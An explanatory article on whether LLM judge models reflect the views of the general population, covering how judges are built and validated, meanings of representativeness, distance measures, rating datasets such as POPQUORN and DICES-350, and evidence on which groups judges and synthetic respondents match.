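# Do AI judge models represent the views of the general population?

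## Judge models and what it means for one to represent a population

A judge model is a language model that scores, ranks or labels text in place of a human rater. Companies use judge models to grade chatbot replies, and social scientists use them to label thousands of posts and comments. Nearly all of this work used to be done by paid raters, also called annotators, who read each text and record a judgment. Judge models are cheaper, and they spare people from reading large amounts of abusive text.

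Some of these tasks have a correct answer that anyone can check, but many don't. Whether a comment is offensive, an email is polite or a chatbot's reply is safe depends on who is reading, and readers' answers vary partly with age, race and education. It therefore matters whose judgment a judge model's label stands in for. A common argument is that a model trained on text by very many people will judge roughly as most people would. Some researchers reply that judge models match certain groups better than others. Others think the gaps between groups are small compared with other causes of disagreement, and still others consider matching the majority a poor goal. Much of the dispute is about what "represent" means.

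### What a judge model does

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating task as having three parts: a text, instructions for rating it, and a fixed list of permitted answers. In single-output grading, the judge model rates one text, for instance with yes or no for "toxic", or a number from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two replies to the same request. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also tests a hybrid, in which the judge scores both texts within a single prompt. Judges often favour a reply because of its position in the prompt, so Wang, Zhang and Choi run every pair twice, once in each order, and average the results.

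*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists two common additions to the question in a judge's prompt: a reference answer to compare against, and a rubric that spells out criteria such as accuracy or clarity. Most judges in use are default judges, meaning that their prompts don't name a person or group to answer on behalf of.

People may use a judge's output to block every text it marks as toxic, to estimate how common toxicity is by counting those texts, or to rank two chatbots by how often each one wins. Developers also train other models on judgments. A reward model, which is closely related to a judge, learns from preference data to give answers a numerical score, and developers use that score to train further models. Any leaning in the score can spread to those models.

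### How training produces a judge

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens, 85.3% of which came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. The more frequent a pattern is in the text, the more frequent it becomes in the model's output. The argument that a judge will resemble most people starts from this, but an obvious worry is that some people write more on the web than others.

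The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it in two much smaller stages on selected data. In post-training, they trained it on examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check or score well. For the larger model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

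Far fewer people contribute to those nine days. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) name three groups who shape a model: internet users who write the training text, crowdworkers who give feedback, and the designers. "Trained on text by very many people" describes pretraining fairly but fits post-training much less well, and nearly every judge in practical use is instruction-tuned, meaning that it has been through post-training. Researchers separate the effects of the two stages by comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

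### How researchers read a judge's answer

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and researchers can read a judgment directly from those probabilities. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) write a prompt that contains the question, the text and five options lettered A to E, and ends where the answer's letter should come. They take the model's probabilities for the five letters and rescale them to add up to 1. These rescaled probabilities are the model's answer distribution.

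One of their examples is an angry Reddit comment about abortion laws, rated from A ("not offensive at all") to E ("very offensive"). Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, assigned a probability of 0% to A, 7% to B, 40% to C, 52% to D and 1% to E. The most probable option is D, or 4 out of 5, while the probability-weighted mean is 3.47. The two methods can rank texts differently, and Wang and colleagues found the mean more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons against human preferences. Taking only the top option produces many ties and loses slight preferences.

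They also found that the judge's distribution narrows when the prompt asks for a written explanation before the verdict. When GPT-4o scored replies one at a time on a standard preference dataset, the average spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. So changing the prompt alone can make a judge look more or less certain. It is an empirical question whether a judge's 52% probability on D means that roughly 52% of people would choose D, and post-training tends to concentrate the probabilities on fewer answers.

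### How developers usually validate a judge

In the standard check, several people rate each text in a test set. The evaluators merge those ratings into one "gold label", usually the answer most raters gave and sometimes an average score, and then measure how often or how closely the judge matches it. Guerdan and colleagues call the merging step hard aggregation when it keeps only the most common answer, and soft aggregation when it keeps the share of raters who gave each answer. They note that soft aggregation is rare in the validation of judges.

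In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of check on 11 models and 20 datasets. For categories such as yes and no, they used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For graded scores, they used Spearman's correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores put the texts in the same order. GPT-4o's kappa averaged only 0.28 but varied widely, from 0.84 on one test of which reply follows an instruction better to below zero on the safety of chatbot conversations. Models often declined to rate sensitive material, and the researchers filled those gaps with random answers, which partly explains the poor safety result. They recommend validating a judge separately for each task.

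Humans do not always match the merged label either. On one of those safety datasets, a typical single rater reached a kappa of only 0.32 with the pooled answer of all the raters. When raters disagree that much, a merged label leaves out most of what they said. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model's label with each rater's, because a majority label can hide the views of raters from smaller groups.

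### Four meanings of "representing the population"

The word "representative" has never had one agreed meaning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe meanings that include "typical", "a proportionate match" and "inclusive of everyone". They trace the dispute among statisticians to the 1890s, when Anders Kiaer proposed surveying an "approximate miniature" of a country instead of counting all of it. Four meanings matter for judge models, and an invented example shows how they differ.

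Suppose that group A makes up 80% of a population and group B the other 20%. If 30% of group A and 70% of group B find an online comment offensive, the share across the whole population is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%.

A judge can represent this population by giving the majority answer, "not offensive". That answer matches the view of 62% of people overall, more than any other fixed answer. It matches the view of 70% of group A and 30% of group B. The majority answer can be hard to establish because test sets often have only a few raters per text. If three people drawn at random from this population rate the comment, at least two will call it offensive about 32% of the time, and the gold label will then differ from the population's majority answer.

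The judge can instead estimate the average. The correct output is then a number, 38%, and the question in the prompt changes to match. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Do you find this comment toxic?" with a request for the percentage of a named group that would find it toxic. It defines the target as the mean of the judgments that the group's members would themselves give. An estimate of this kind for a named group is a group estimate, and the correct group estimates here are 30% for A and 70% for B. A judge could get both numbers right even if its own yes-or-no label disagreed with most of group B.

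Reproducing the answer distribution is more demanding. With only two possible answers, the average determines the whole distribution, but on a five-point scale the same average can come from people who agree on the middle or people who split between the ends. A judge that reproduces the distribution will also score lower on the usual test, which is how often it agrees with individual people. Suppose it answers "offensive" in 38% of runs and "not offensive" in 62%, exactly as the population does. The chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen person is 0.38² + 0.62², or about 53%. A judge that always gives the majority answer agrees 62% of the time, so anyone who selects judges by agreement rate will pick that one, even though it never gives the minority's answer.

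Finally, a judge can represent the population by doing equally well for each group. The majority answer does badly by this standard, at 70% against 30%. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no single set of answers can match every group perfectly when the groups differ. A judge that aims for equal treatment has to answer separately for each group or give answers that fit all of them imperfectly.

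### The similarity score

A measure of the distance between two distributions of answers on a rating scale should respect the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that predicts "a fair amount" is closer than one that predicts "not at all", but several standard measures of divergence would score the two models the same. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the earth mover's distance (EMD), also known as the Wasserstein distance, to compare models with public opinion polls, and Occhipinti and colleagues applied it to judges. EMD is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale.

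The calculation takes one line. For a scale with K points, let P₁, P₂ and so on be the cumulative shares of one distribution (the share at point 1, the share at points 1 and 2 together, and so on), and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be those of the other. Then:

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|

s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1)

The EMD is largest, at K − 1, when the two distributions are entirely at opposite ends of the scale. So s ranges from 0 (as different as possible) to 1 (identical).

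Four men and four women rated the Reddit comment about abortion laws on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The number of men choosing each point, in order, was 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, and the number of women was 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. Both groups average 2.5 out of 5, so comparing averages shows no difference. The cumulative shares over the first four points are 0, 0.5, 1, 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 for the women. The gaps between them are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to an EMD of 1. This gives s = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

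The measure s gives vague predictions high scores, so 0.75 is not necessarily a good result. A judge that put 20% on every option, whatever the text, would score 0.78 against these men and 0.85 against these women. For this comment, Llama 3.1 70B put over half its probability on a rating that none of the eight people chose, and it scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also check how often the judge's most probable option is the group's most common answer, and a judge cannot do well on that check by spreading its probability evenly. Small panels also add noise, because with four raters, one person's change of mind moves a quarter of the distribution.

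With two possible answers the formula shrinks to 1 minus the gap between two percentages, so it applies easily to groups A and B.

| Judge's probability for "offensive" | s, everyone | s, group A | s, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the majority answer, with certainty) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 38% (the population's own distribution) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 50% (equal distance from both groups) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

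A judge that reproduces the population perfectly still fits group A much better than group B because A is larger. A judge adjusted to fit both groups equally well would be less accurate for the population as a whole.

### The two main sets of ratings

To measure any of this, researchers need many ratings of the same text and information about the raters. Few datasets have both, and much of the research relies on the same two.

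*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a collection of 45,000 ratings and other responses by 1,484 people. Pei and Jurgens recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and matched the sample to the US population on sex, age and race. Two of POPQUORN's four tasks, rating offensiveness and rating politeness, recur in studies of judge models. Both use a scale from 1 to 5. For offensiveness, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings to 1,500 Reddit comments, about 8.7 per comment. For politeness, 506 people gave 25,042 ratings to 3,718 emails from the energy company Enron, about 6.7 per email. Pei and Jurgens chose mostly borderline Reddit comments, where they expected a rater's background to matter most, so the offensiveness task probably shows more disagreement than a random sample of Reddit comments would.

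POPQUORN mirrors the population, so it has few raters from small groups. Brown and colleagues counted 65 of the 262 offensiveness raters who did not identify as white, or about two per comment from all such backgrounds combined. Some studies reduce the data further. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) keeps three ratings per text to even out the numbers. Averages over hundreds of comments can still be informative, but the distribution of one small group's ratings on a single comment hardly is.

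DICES-350 has the opposite strengths. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 US raters assess the last reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Dropping 19 raters for careless work left 104 ratings per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rater's overall verdict is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if there is an "unsure" but no "yes", and "safe" only if every answer is "no". Even under this strict rule, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe". Each conversation also has a label from a trust and safety specialist.

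With over 100 ratings per text, the distribution of ratings within a group of twenty-odd people starts to be informative. But the researchers aimed for equal numbers in each combination of age and ethnic group, so the pool is not representative of the country. Only 25 of the 104 raters are white, for example. A plain average over such a pool does not estimate what the public thinks. In the invented population, a panel with equal numbers from groups A and B would put the share who find the comment offensive at 50%, when the true figure is 38%. Getting the true figure requires weighting the two groups by their real sizes.

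## The case that a broadly trained model estimates what most people think

The argument that a judge model will agree with most people starts from its training text, which a very large number of people wrote. Much of that text contains judgments, such as complaints about rude emails, arguments over jokes and warnings about bad advice. Pretraining makes a model favour patterns that are frequent in its training text, so if most writers who mention a certain insult treat it as offensive, the model becomes more likely to do so. Its answer to "Is this offensive?" should therefore be close to the average contributor's answer.

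Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) set out this reasoning in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* before testing it. They describe models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", a phrase they take from *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* by Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024). In 2023, the psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues had written that models' output can "indirectly capture millions of human minds". Kevin Newsom, a US appeals court judge, has used a version of the argument to suggest consulting chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words.

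When many people guess how many jelly beans are in a jar, the average guess is usually closer to the true number than most of the individual guesses. If a model's answer is already a kind of average of many people's answers, one answer from a model could be better than one answer from a person.

In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) measured how many people it takes to outperform GPT-4 at rating English words. He took four sets of published ratings and had both GPT-4 and new people rate the same words. He then counted how many of the new people he had to average before their ratings tracked the published ones better than GPT-4's did. It took two people for how closely two uses of a word are related, three for how concrete a word is, five to eight for how much a word sounds like what it means, and eleven for how positive or negative it is. GPT-4 is now several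 generations old, and the counts shift somewhat with the measure of correlation, but two to eleven people is still far fewer than millions. Trott adds that it matters which people the model resembles, as well as how many.

### Coverage, weighting and read-out

The argument requires three things. The training text must cover the views of the whole population (coverage). Each view must count in proportion to the number of people who hold it (weighting). The model's answer to the prompt must reflect what it learned from the text (faithful read-out).

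The training text contains little from people who rarely write online, and little on subjects that people have views on but seldom write about. A model still gives an answer in these cases, but it has to extrapolate from what other people wrote.

Even when the training text covers every group, it can weight them wrongly, because people who write more contribute more of the text. In the invented population from the previous section, 30% of group A and 70% of group B find a comment offensive, and group A is four times as large, so 38% of the whole population finds it offensive. Suppose each member of group B writes four times as much as each member of group A. Half of the text then comes from group B, and a model that averages the text perfectly will estimate 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%.

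The opinion itself can also affect who writes. People who find a comment offensive are probably more likely to say so online than people who don't. If 38 of every 100 people find it offensive and write two posts each, while the other 62 write one each, about 55% of the posts will call the comment offensive even though most people don't think it is.

Post-training and the wording of the prompt affect how a model turns what it has learned into an answer. A model might have learned the right proportion of people who find a statement offensive and still answer "offensive" with near certainty because its developers trained it to be cautious. Nguyen and colleagues say that the link between a model's confidence and the share of people who agree is "not theoretically substantiated" and rests on empirical demonstrations. When they tested models as aggregators, they found only a modest match.

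### Algorithmic fidelity

An early attempt to deal with the weighting problem came from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that internet users do not represent the public. They proposed that a model contains many distributions of opinion, one for each kind of person, and that the right prompt can bring out the one a researcher wants. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely these distributions match those of real groups.

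This is a weaker claim than the crowdsourcing argument. It allows that a model's unprompted answer may be a poor average, as long as its answers for particular kinds of people are good. Researchers can then supply the correct weights themselves. If V is a vote or an opinion and B is a person's background, the overall share is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The training text gives the wrong P(B), so Argyle and colleagues took the backgrounds from a nationally representative survey instead. In the invented example, weighting the groups 80/20 turns the estimate of 50% back into 38%. The method can't repair P(V | B), however. If offended people write more than others within each group, the estimate for each group will still be too high.

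They tested the idea on GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they wrote a short first-person description of the participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party and several other traits. They then measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. Researchers now call a model used this way a synthetic respondent.

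GPT-3's estimates of the overall vote shares were close to the survey's. It put Mitt Romney's share at 39.1% in 2012, when 40.4% of the survey's participants reported voting for him. It put Donald Trump's share at 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% in the survey, and at 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The model's training text ended in 2019, so it included no reports of the 2020 result.

The descriptions included each person's party, though, and for many Americans party nearly determines the vote. The model correctly predicted the reported vote of 97% of strong partisans in all three elections. For independents who leaned toward neither party, it was right 59%, 62% and 53% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues point out that these voters are hard for anyone to predict. But the result shows that the model had learned how Republicans and Democrats vote, which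 is much easier than learning how a given group will react to a new comment.

### Treating a group's view as something to estimate

Amin and colleagues make the strongest current case, and they don't assume that a model's answer is the average person's. They ask the model to estimate a group's views, such as the percentage of women who would find a comment toxic. They then compare its error with that of a handful of human raters, the realistic alternative.

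Nobody can observe the true percentage, because that would take a rating from every member of the group. A person who guesses it, a model that guesses it and a small panel of raters are all estimators of the same unseen number, and each of them has an expected squared error. For the average of k estimates of the same kind, that error is

expected squared error = bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V/k

Bias is the average gap between the estimates and the truth. If a model's estimates for a comment average 58% and the truth is 38%, its bias is 20 percentage points. Collecting more estimates of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

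V is the variance, which measures how widely single estimates scatter around their own average. The correlation, ρ, measures how strongly different estimates tend to err in the same direction. Raters who share a culture may make similar mistakes, and so may models trained on similar text.

Averaging removes only part of the variance. If k estimates each have variance V and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is [kV + k(k − 1)ρV]/k², which simplifies to ρV + (1 − ρ)V/k. As k grows, the second term shrinks, but the first, which reflects what the estimates share, stays the same. With V = 0.04 and ρ = 0.25, for example, the variance falls from 0.04 for one estimate to 0.013 for ten, and adding more estimates can't bring it below 0.01.

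Amin and colleagues also divide bias into two parts. One comes from a wrong idea of who is in the group, and the other from errors in turning that idea into a number. In their example, an older person estimates how Gen Z would judge the slang term "slay". That person may think mainly of the few young people they know, and may hear the word as violent when young people mean it as praise.

This division matches the three assumptions. Gaps in coverage and wrong weights give a model a wrong picture of the group, while a poor read-out distorts the number. In the invented population, a model that treats groups A and B as equal in size estimates 50% instead of 38%, a bias of 0.12. The wrong group sizes would not bias the estimate if the two groups agreed about the comment.

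When both parts of the bias have the same sign, the squared bias is larger than the sum of their separate squares, since (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Two biases of −0.1 produce a squared bias of 0.04, twice what they would contribute separately. Amin and colleagues expect the two biases to have the same sign often when people estimate the views of a group they don't belong to. A man estimating women's views of harassment may know few of the women who are most sensitive to it, and may also start from his own higher threshold. Both errors make his estimate too low. A model's two errors come from different stages of its training, so they are less likely to have the same sign and may even cancel.

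### How many people one estimate is worth

The formula explains how a model can estimate a group's view more accurately than a member of that group. Suppose a researcher picks one person at random from the invented population and uses that person's label as the estimate, with 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". The label is unbiased, because it averages 0.38 over many picks. But a single label can only be 0 or 1, and both are far from 0.38. Because the label is unbiased, its expected squared error equals its variance, which is 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236.

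One person is a noisy guide to the opinions of a group, and defining the group more narrowly helps less than one might expect. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared pairs of Americans who had the same region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income. Their answers to opinion surveys agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4 to 0.5.

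A model whose estimates have a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 has an expected squared error of 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05. The average of n independent labels has an expected squared error of 0.236/n, so the model is as accurate as the average of about five labels (0.236/0.05). If the model's bias is 0.4, its error rises to 0.17 and it is equivalent to only about 1.4 labels.

| Estimate of the true 38% | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Worth in labels |
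|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's own label | 0 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 1 |
| Average of five people's labels | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 5 |
| Model with small bias, one run | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| Same model, average of endless independent runs | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 5.9 |
| Model with large bias, one run | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.4 |

Running the less biased model repeatedly never makes it worth more than six people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops the same idea for surveys, converting a model's mismatch with real respondents into an effective human sample size. It warns that a large number of synthetic answers can look precise and still be systematically wrong. A huge sample removes random error but not bias, which helps explain how a model trained on text by millions of people could be worth only a few of them.

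Models are also most useful on texts that divide people. If only 5% of the population found the comment offensive, a single person's label would have an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048. A model with a squared error of 0.05 would then be slightly less useful than that one label.

Even a small error can produce the wrong majority answer. If the less biased model overestimates, its estimates centre on 58%, and most of its runs will put the majority on the wrong side. Five random people would also produce the wrong majority about 28% of the time, but five new people might well correct the mistake, while the model would tend to repeat it.

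### What Amin and colleagues tested

The main experiment used 120 online comments, chosen to vary in toxicity and in the group they were about. US crowdworkers rated each comment on a five-level scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". The share of a demographic group's raters who chose one of the two toxic levels served as that group's true percentage. About 55 women and 54 men rated each comment. Amin and colleagues recruited non-binary raters themselves and obtained only about 15 per comment.

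The group estimates came from different people, who saw the comment and the definitions of toxicity and estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would rate it toxic. The models received closely matching instructions, and neither they nor the people saw any of the actual ratings. The researchers then repeatedly drew between one and ten estimates or labels at random to see how the error changed with the number drawn.

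Even the true percentages are approximate. If 38% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of 55 raters has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the average of 15 has one of about 12. The results for non-binary people are therefore much less certain than the others.

In a comparison using three GPT models, a single model estimate of women's judgments was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. The choice of model mattered a good deal. Some models from other families did worse than people estimating a group's judgments, and larger models weren't always better.

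People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would call a comment toxic. For all three groups, a single estimate from one of the GPT models had a smaller error than a single person's estimate. Averaging several people's estimates helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off, as the formula predicts when people's errors are partly shared. Averaging repeated runs of one model helped little because the runs hardly varied. Combining models from different families reduced the error a little more, though the mixture was often worse than the best single model.

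People did worse when they estimated for another group. Error rose a lot when women estimated men's judgments and less when men estimated women's. The model's error stayed fairly steady across groups. These results fit the idea that people's two kinds of bias reinforce each other, but the experiment didn't measure them separately.

Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions gave some evidence on the read-out. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, post-training raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098 but cut the variance by a factor of 33. A Mistral model changed in the same way. The base models' average bias was low partly because overestimates on some comments cancelled underestimates on others, so individual estimates weren't necessarily close. Still, post-training seems to make a model much more consistent and somewhat less accurate on average.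 When the researchers used only one estimate, the lower variance outweighed the extra bias.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Amin and colleagues used DICES-350, the chatbot safety conversations with over 100 raters each, to test models on narrower and rarer groups. The error rose for all 16 models as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. It was also generally higher for less common racial and age groups.

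In a second sequence, several models' error fell as the target narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education. The researchers suggest that the training text may represent these young men unusually well. Narrowness alone therefore doesn't explain the increase in error in the first sequence. Some of that increase could also come from the ratings, since a narrower group has fewer raters and a less certain true percentage.

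A model can also have a low average error without distinguishing between groups at all. If it estimates roughly how toxic most people find each comment, it will score well for women, men and non-binary people even if it gives the same answer for all three. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether the difference between the model's estimates for two groups followed the difference between those groups' true percentages from comment to comment.

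The best models and people did about equally well at estimating the differences between women and men. People did clearly better than most models at estimating the differences between men and non-binary people. When people estimated for their own group, their estimates of these differences correlated at 0.31 with the true ones, compared with 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.07 for a version of Qwen3 with reasoning turned on. Only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human figure. Women and non-binary people differed too little for the test to be informative. Even 0.31 is a weak correlation, and the small number of non-binary raters probably lowered the correlations for both people and models.

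This is the most serious limit on the case for group estimates. Someone who asks how non-binary people view a comment usually wants to know where their view differs from other people's, and most of the models got that difference wrong.

### When reasoning makes an estimate worse

Explicit reasoning often made the models less accurate. For example, one comment contained the words "men are trash". A Qwen3 model reasoned that the comment targeted men, not non-binary people, and estimated that 42% of non-binary people would call it toxic. Among the non-binary raters, 89% did.

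Amin and colleagues call this "criterion drift". The model starts by estimating how many people would object but ends up applying a definition of toxicity. In the cases they examined, the drift lowered the estimates. This made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more accurate, since its estimates had averaged 79% when the true average was 63%, but made a larger version less accurate, since its average was already slightly too low at 61%. The researchers read only a sample of the reasoning, so the explanation is preliminary, but it fits the direction of the errors.

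Defining the categories and levels of toxicity in the prompt generally made the open-weight GPT models more accurate. But adding three examples with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate, perhaps because its estimates stuck too closely to the examples.

The experiments cover toxicity and chatbot safety and used raters in the United States. Amin and colleagues warn against extending the result to politics, taste or cultural values without new tests. They estimate only a group's average, so their results don't show whether a model can reproduce the full distribution of answers on a longer rating scale. They also accept that a group may have a right to be asked even when a model's estimate would be more accurate.

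### A group estimate differs from a default judge's verdict

All of these results come from models that were asked to estimate a percentage. A default judge is instead asked for a verdict on a question like "Is this comment toxic?", with no instruction to estimate how many people would agree. The prompt often supplies a definition to apply, so the judge starts roughly where criterion drift ends.

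Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and, in a separate conversation, whether they thought most other people would agree. The two answers differed about 10% of the time, though most of the models gave the same answer to both questions nearly every time. The differences came mostly on aphorisms, where people are more likely to disagree. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of the 21 people who rated it did.

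A verdict also discards information. Suppose 38% of people find a comment offensive, and a judge's internal estimate of that share is exact, but it gives only the majority answer, "not offensive". Read as an estimate of the share, that answer means 0%. Its squared error is 0.38² = 0.144, about the error expected from estimating the share with 1.6 people's labels. A developer who wants the public's view can avoid this loss by asking for the percentage and applying a cutoff afterward.

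## The case that judges agree with some groups more than others

A model can learn only from the views in its training data, and critics of the crowdsourcing argument point out that every stage of development leaves some people out. Some people never go online, some write in languages that developers discard, some write pages that a filter rejects, and very few are paid to rate a chatbot's answers. If the people who remain tend to share certain views, a judge model should agree with them more than with everyone else. Researchers have looked for this pattern by giving models opinion surveys and by comparing judges' ratings with those of raters from different groups.

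### Whose writing reaches a model

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The other 2 billion write none of the web. Wang (2026) breaks down the agency's figures in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The gaps are smaller between urban and rural areas (82% and 63%) and between people aged 15 to 24 and everyone else (86% and 74%). Men and women differ least, at 79% and 74%. If the world has equal numbers of men and women, about 52% of users are men.

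However, most internet use leaves no public text. Someone who watches videos and messages relatives counts as online but adds nothing that a web crawler can collect. On most sites a small minority of users writes most of the public posts. The age, education and politics of these writers affect a model more than those of internet users in general, and are much harder to measure.

Language narrows the pool further. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the latest round of the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs, has covered 66 countries and regions in more than 50 translations. Many training sets, by contrast, are almost entirely English by design. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training text, lists 16 filters that developers apply to web pages, including a small classifier that the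 makers of the RefinedWeb dataset used to detect English. Someone who writes only in Swahili has next to no influence on a model that learns from such a dataset, however much they write.

Developers then filter the remaining pages for quality. In one common method, they pick texts they consider good and train a small classifier to tell those texts from ordinary web pages. They score every page by how much it resembles the good texts and discard the pages with low scores. Other filters detect toxic language or use a language model to rate each page.

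*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that the choice of texts used to define quality heavily influenced which subjects survived the filter. Using a different sample of these texts changed the finished model's test scores more than repeating the training with a different random seed. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that one popular filter probably keeps too much prose and too little code. The texts that define quality also tend to lack variety, according to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), which recommends using filters to remove bad pages and advises against using them to pick a small elite.

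A filter that favours polished prose also favours the people who write it. *Data Caricatures* found that African American Language was better represented in the unfiltered portion of C4, a widely used collection of web pages. But none of these studies measured opinions, and a filter could remove many writers without changing the balance of views on whether an email is polite.

### Who rates the answers

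Companies have occasionally described the people who rate answers in post-training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how AI developers choose the values they train for, collects what Anthropic published in 2022 about the raters for an early assistant. All of them were in the United States, and Anthropic hired them through online job platforms, at first favouring those who produced the most work. About 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, more than 70% had a university degree, and the numbers of men and women were about equal. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the review quotes only a general statement that Anthropic works with several companies that supply such workers.

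OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from the same year, were similar in some ways. Santurkar and colleagues describe them as mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, with hardly any over 65.

These figures are four years old, and developers now get much of their feedback from other models, so nobody outside the companies can say how much raters like these still influence current judges. One test is to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. If the raters' views matter, post-training should move the model towards the views of younger and more educated people. If the web text matters more, the base model should already lean the same way as the tuned version.

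### Do a model's opinions follow its training text?

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' opinions directly with their training data. They used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and voting rights. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans said whether they agreed with the Court's decision. In a case about limits on religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, 53.6% of respondents sided with the Court (77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats).

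The researchers put the same questions to eight instruction-tuned models, 30 times per case with varied wording, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court. To get a comparable number for the training text, they searched five public text collections for documents about each case. For example, a search for "lethal injection" and related terms found 206 documents in Dolma, the collection behind the Allen Institute's early OLMo models. Llama 3 70B then scored each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the researchers converted the average score into a proportion.

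Every model, text collection and group of respondents then had a list of 32 proportions, and the researchers calculated the correlations between the lists. Two versions of OLMo, the only models whose exact pretraining text the researchers could search, correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Most of the eight models did not correlate significantly with the public as a whole, or with Democrats or Republicans separately. GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo were significantly closer to three of the text collections than to the human groups.

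A correlation of 0.63 means that the text accounts for about 40% (0.63²) of the variation in OLMo's answers from case to case. That is a strong link for such a crude measure. But Llama 3 70B, which scored the documents, was also one of the eight models in the test. If language models share a political slant, it would also have affected the document scores and made the text look more like the models than it is. The researchers labelled 80 documents by hand as a check, and their labels correlated with Llama's at 0.68, which leaves room for this kind of error.

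Most of the models also correlated with collections other than their own, so the result doesn't closely link each model to its own data. With only 32 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so a modest link between the models and the public could easily have gone undetected. Llama 3 70B correlated with Democratic respondents (0.48) almost as strongly as with the nearest public equivalent of its own training text (0.53).

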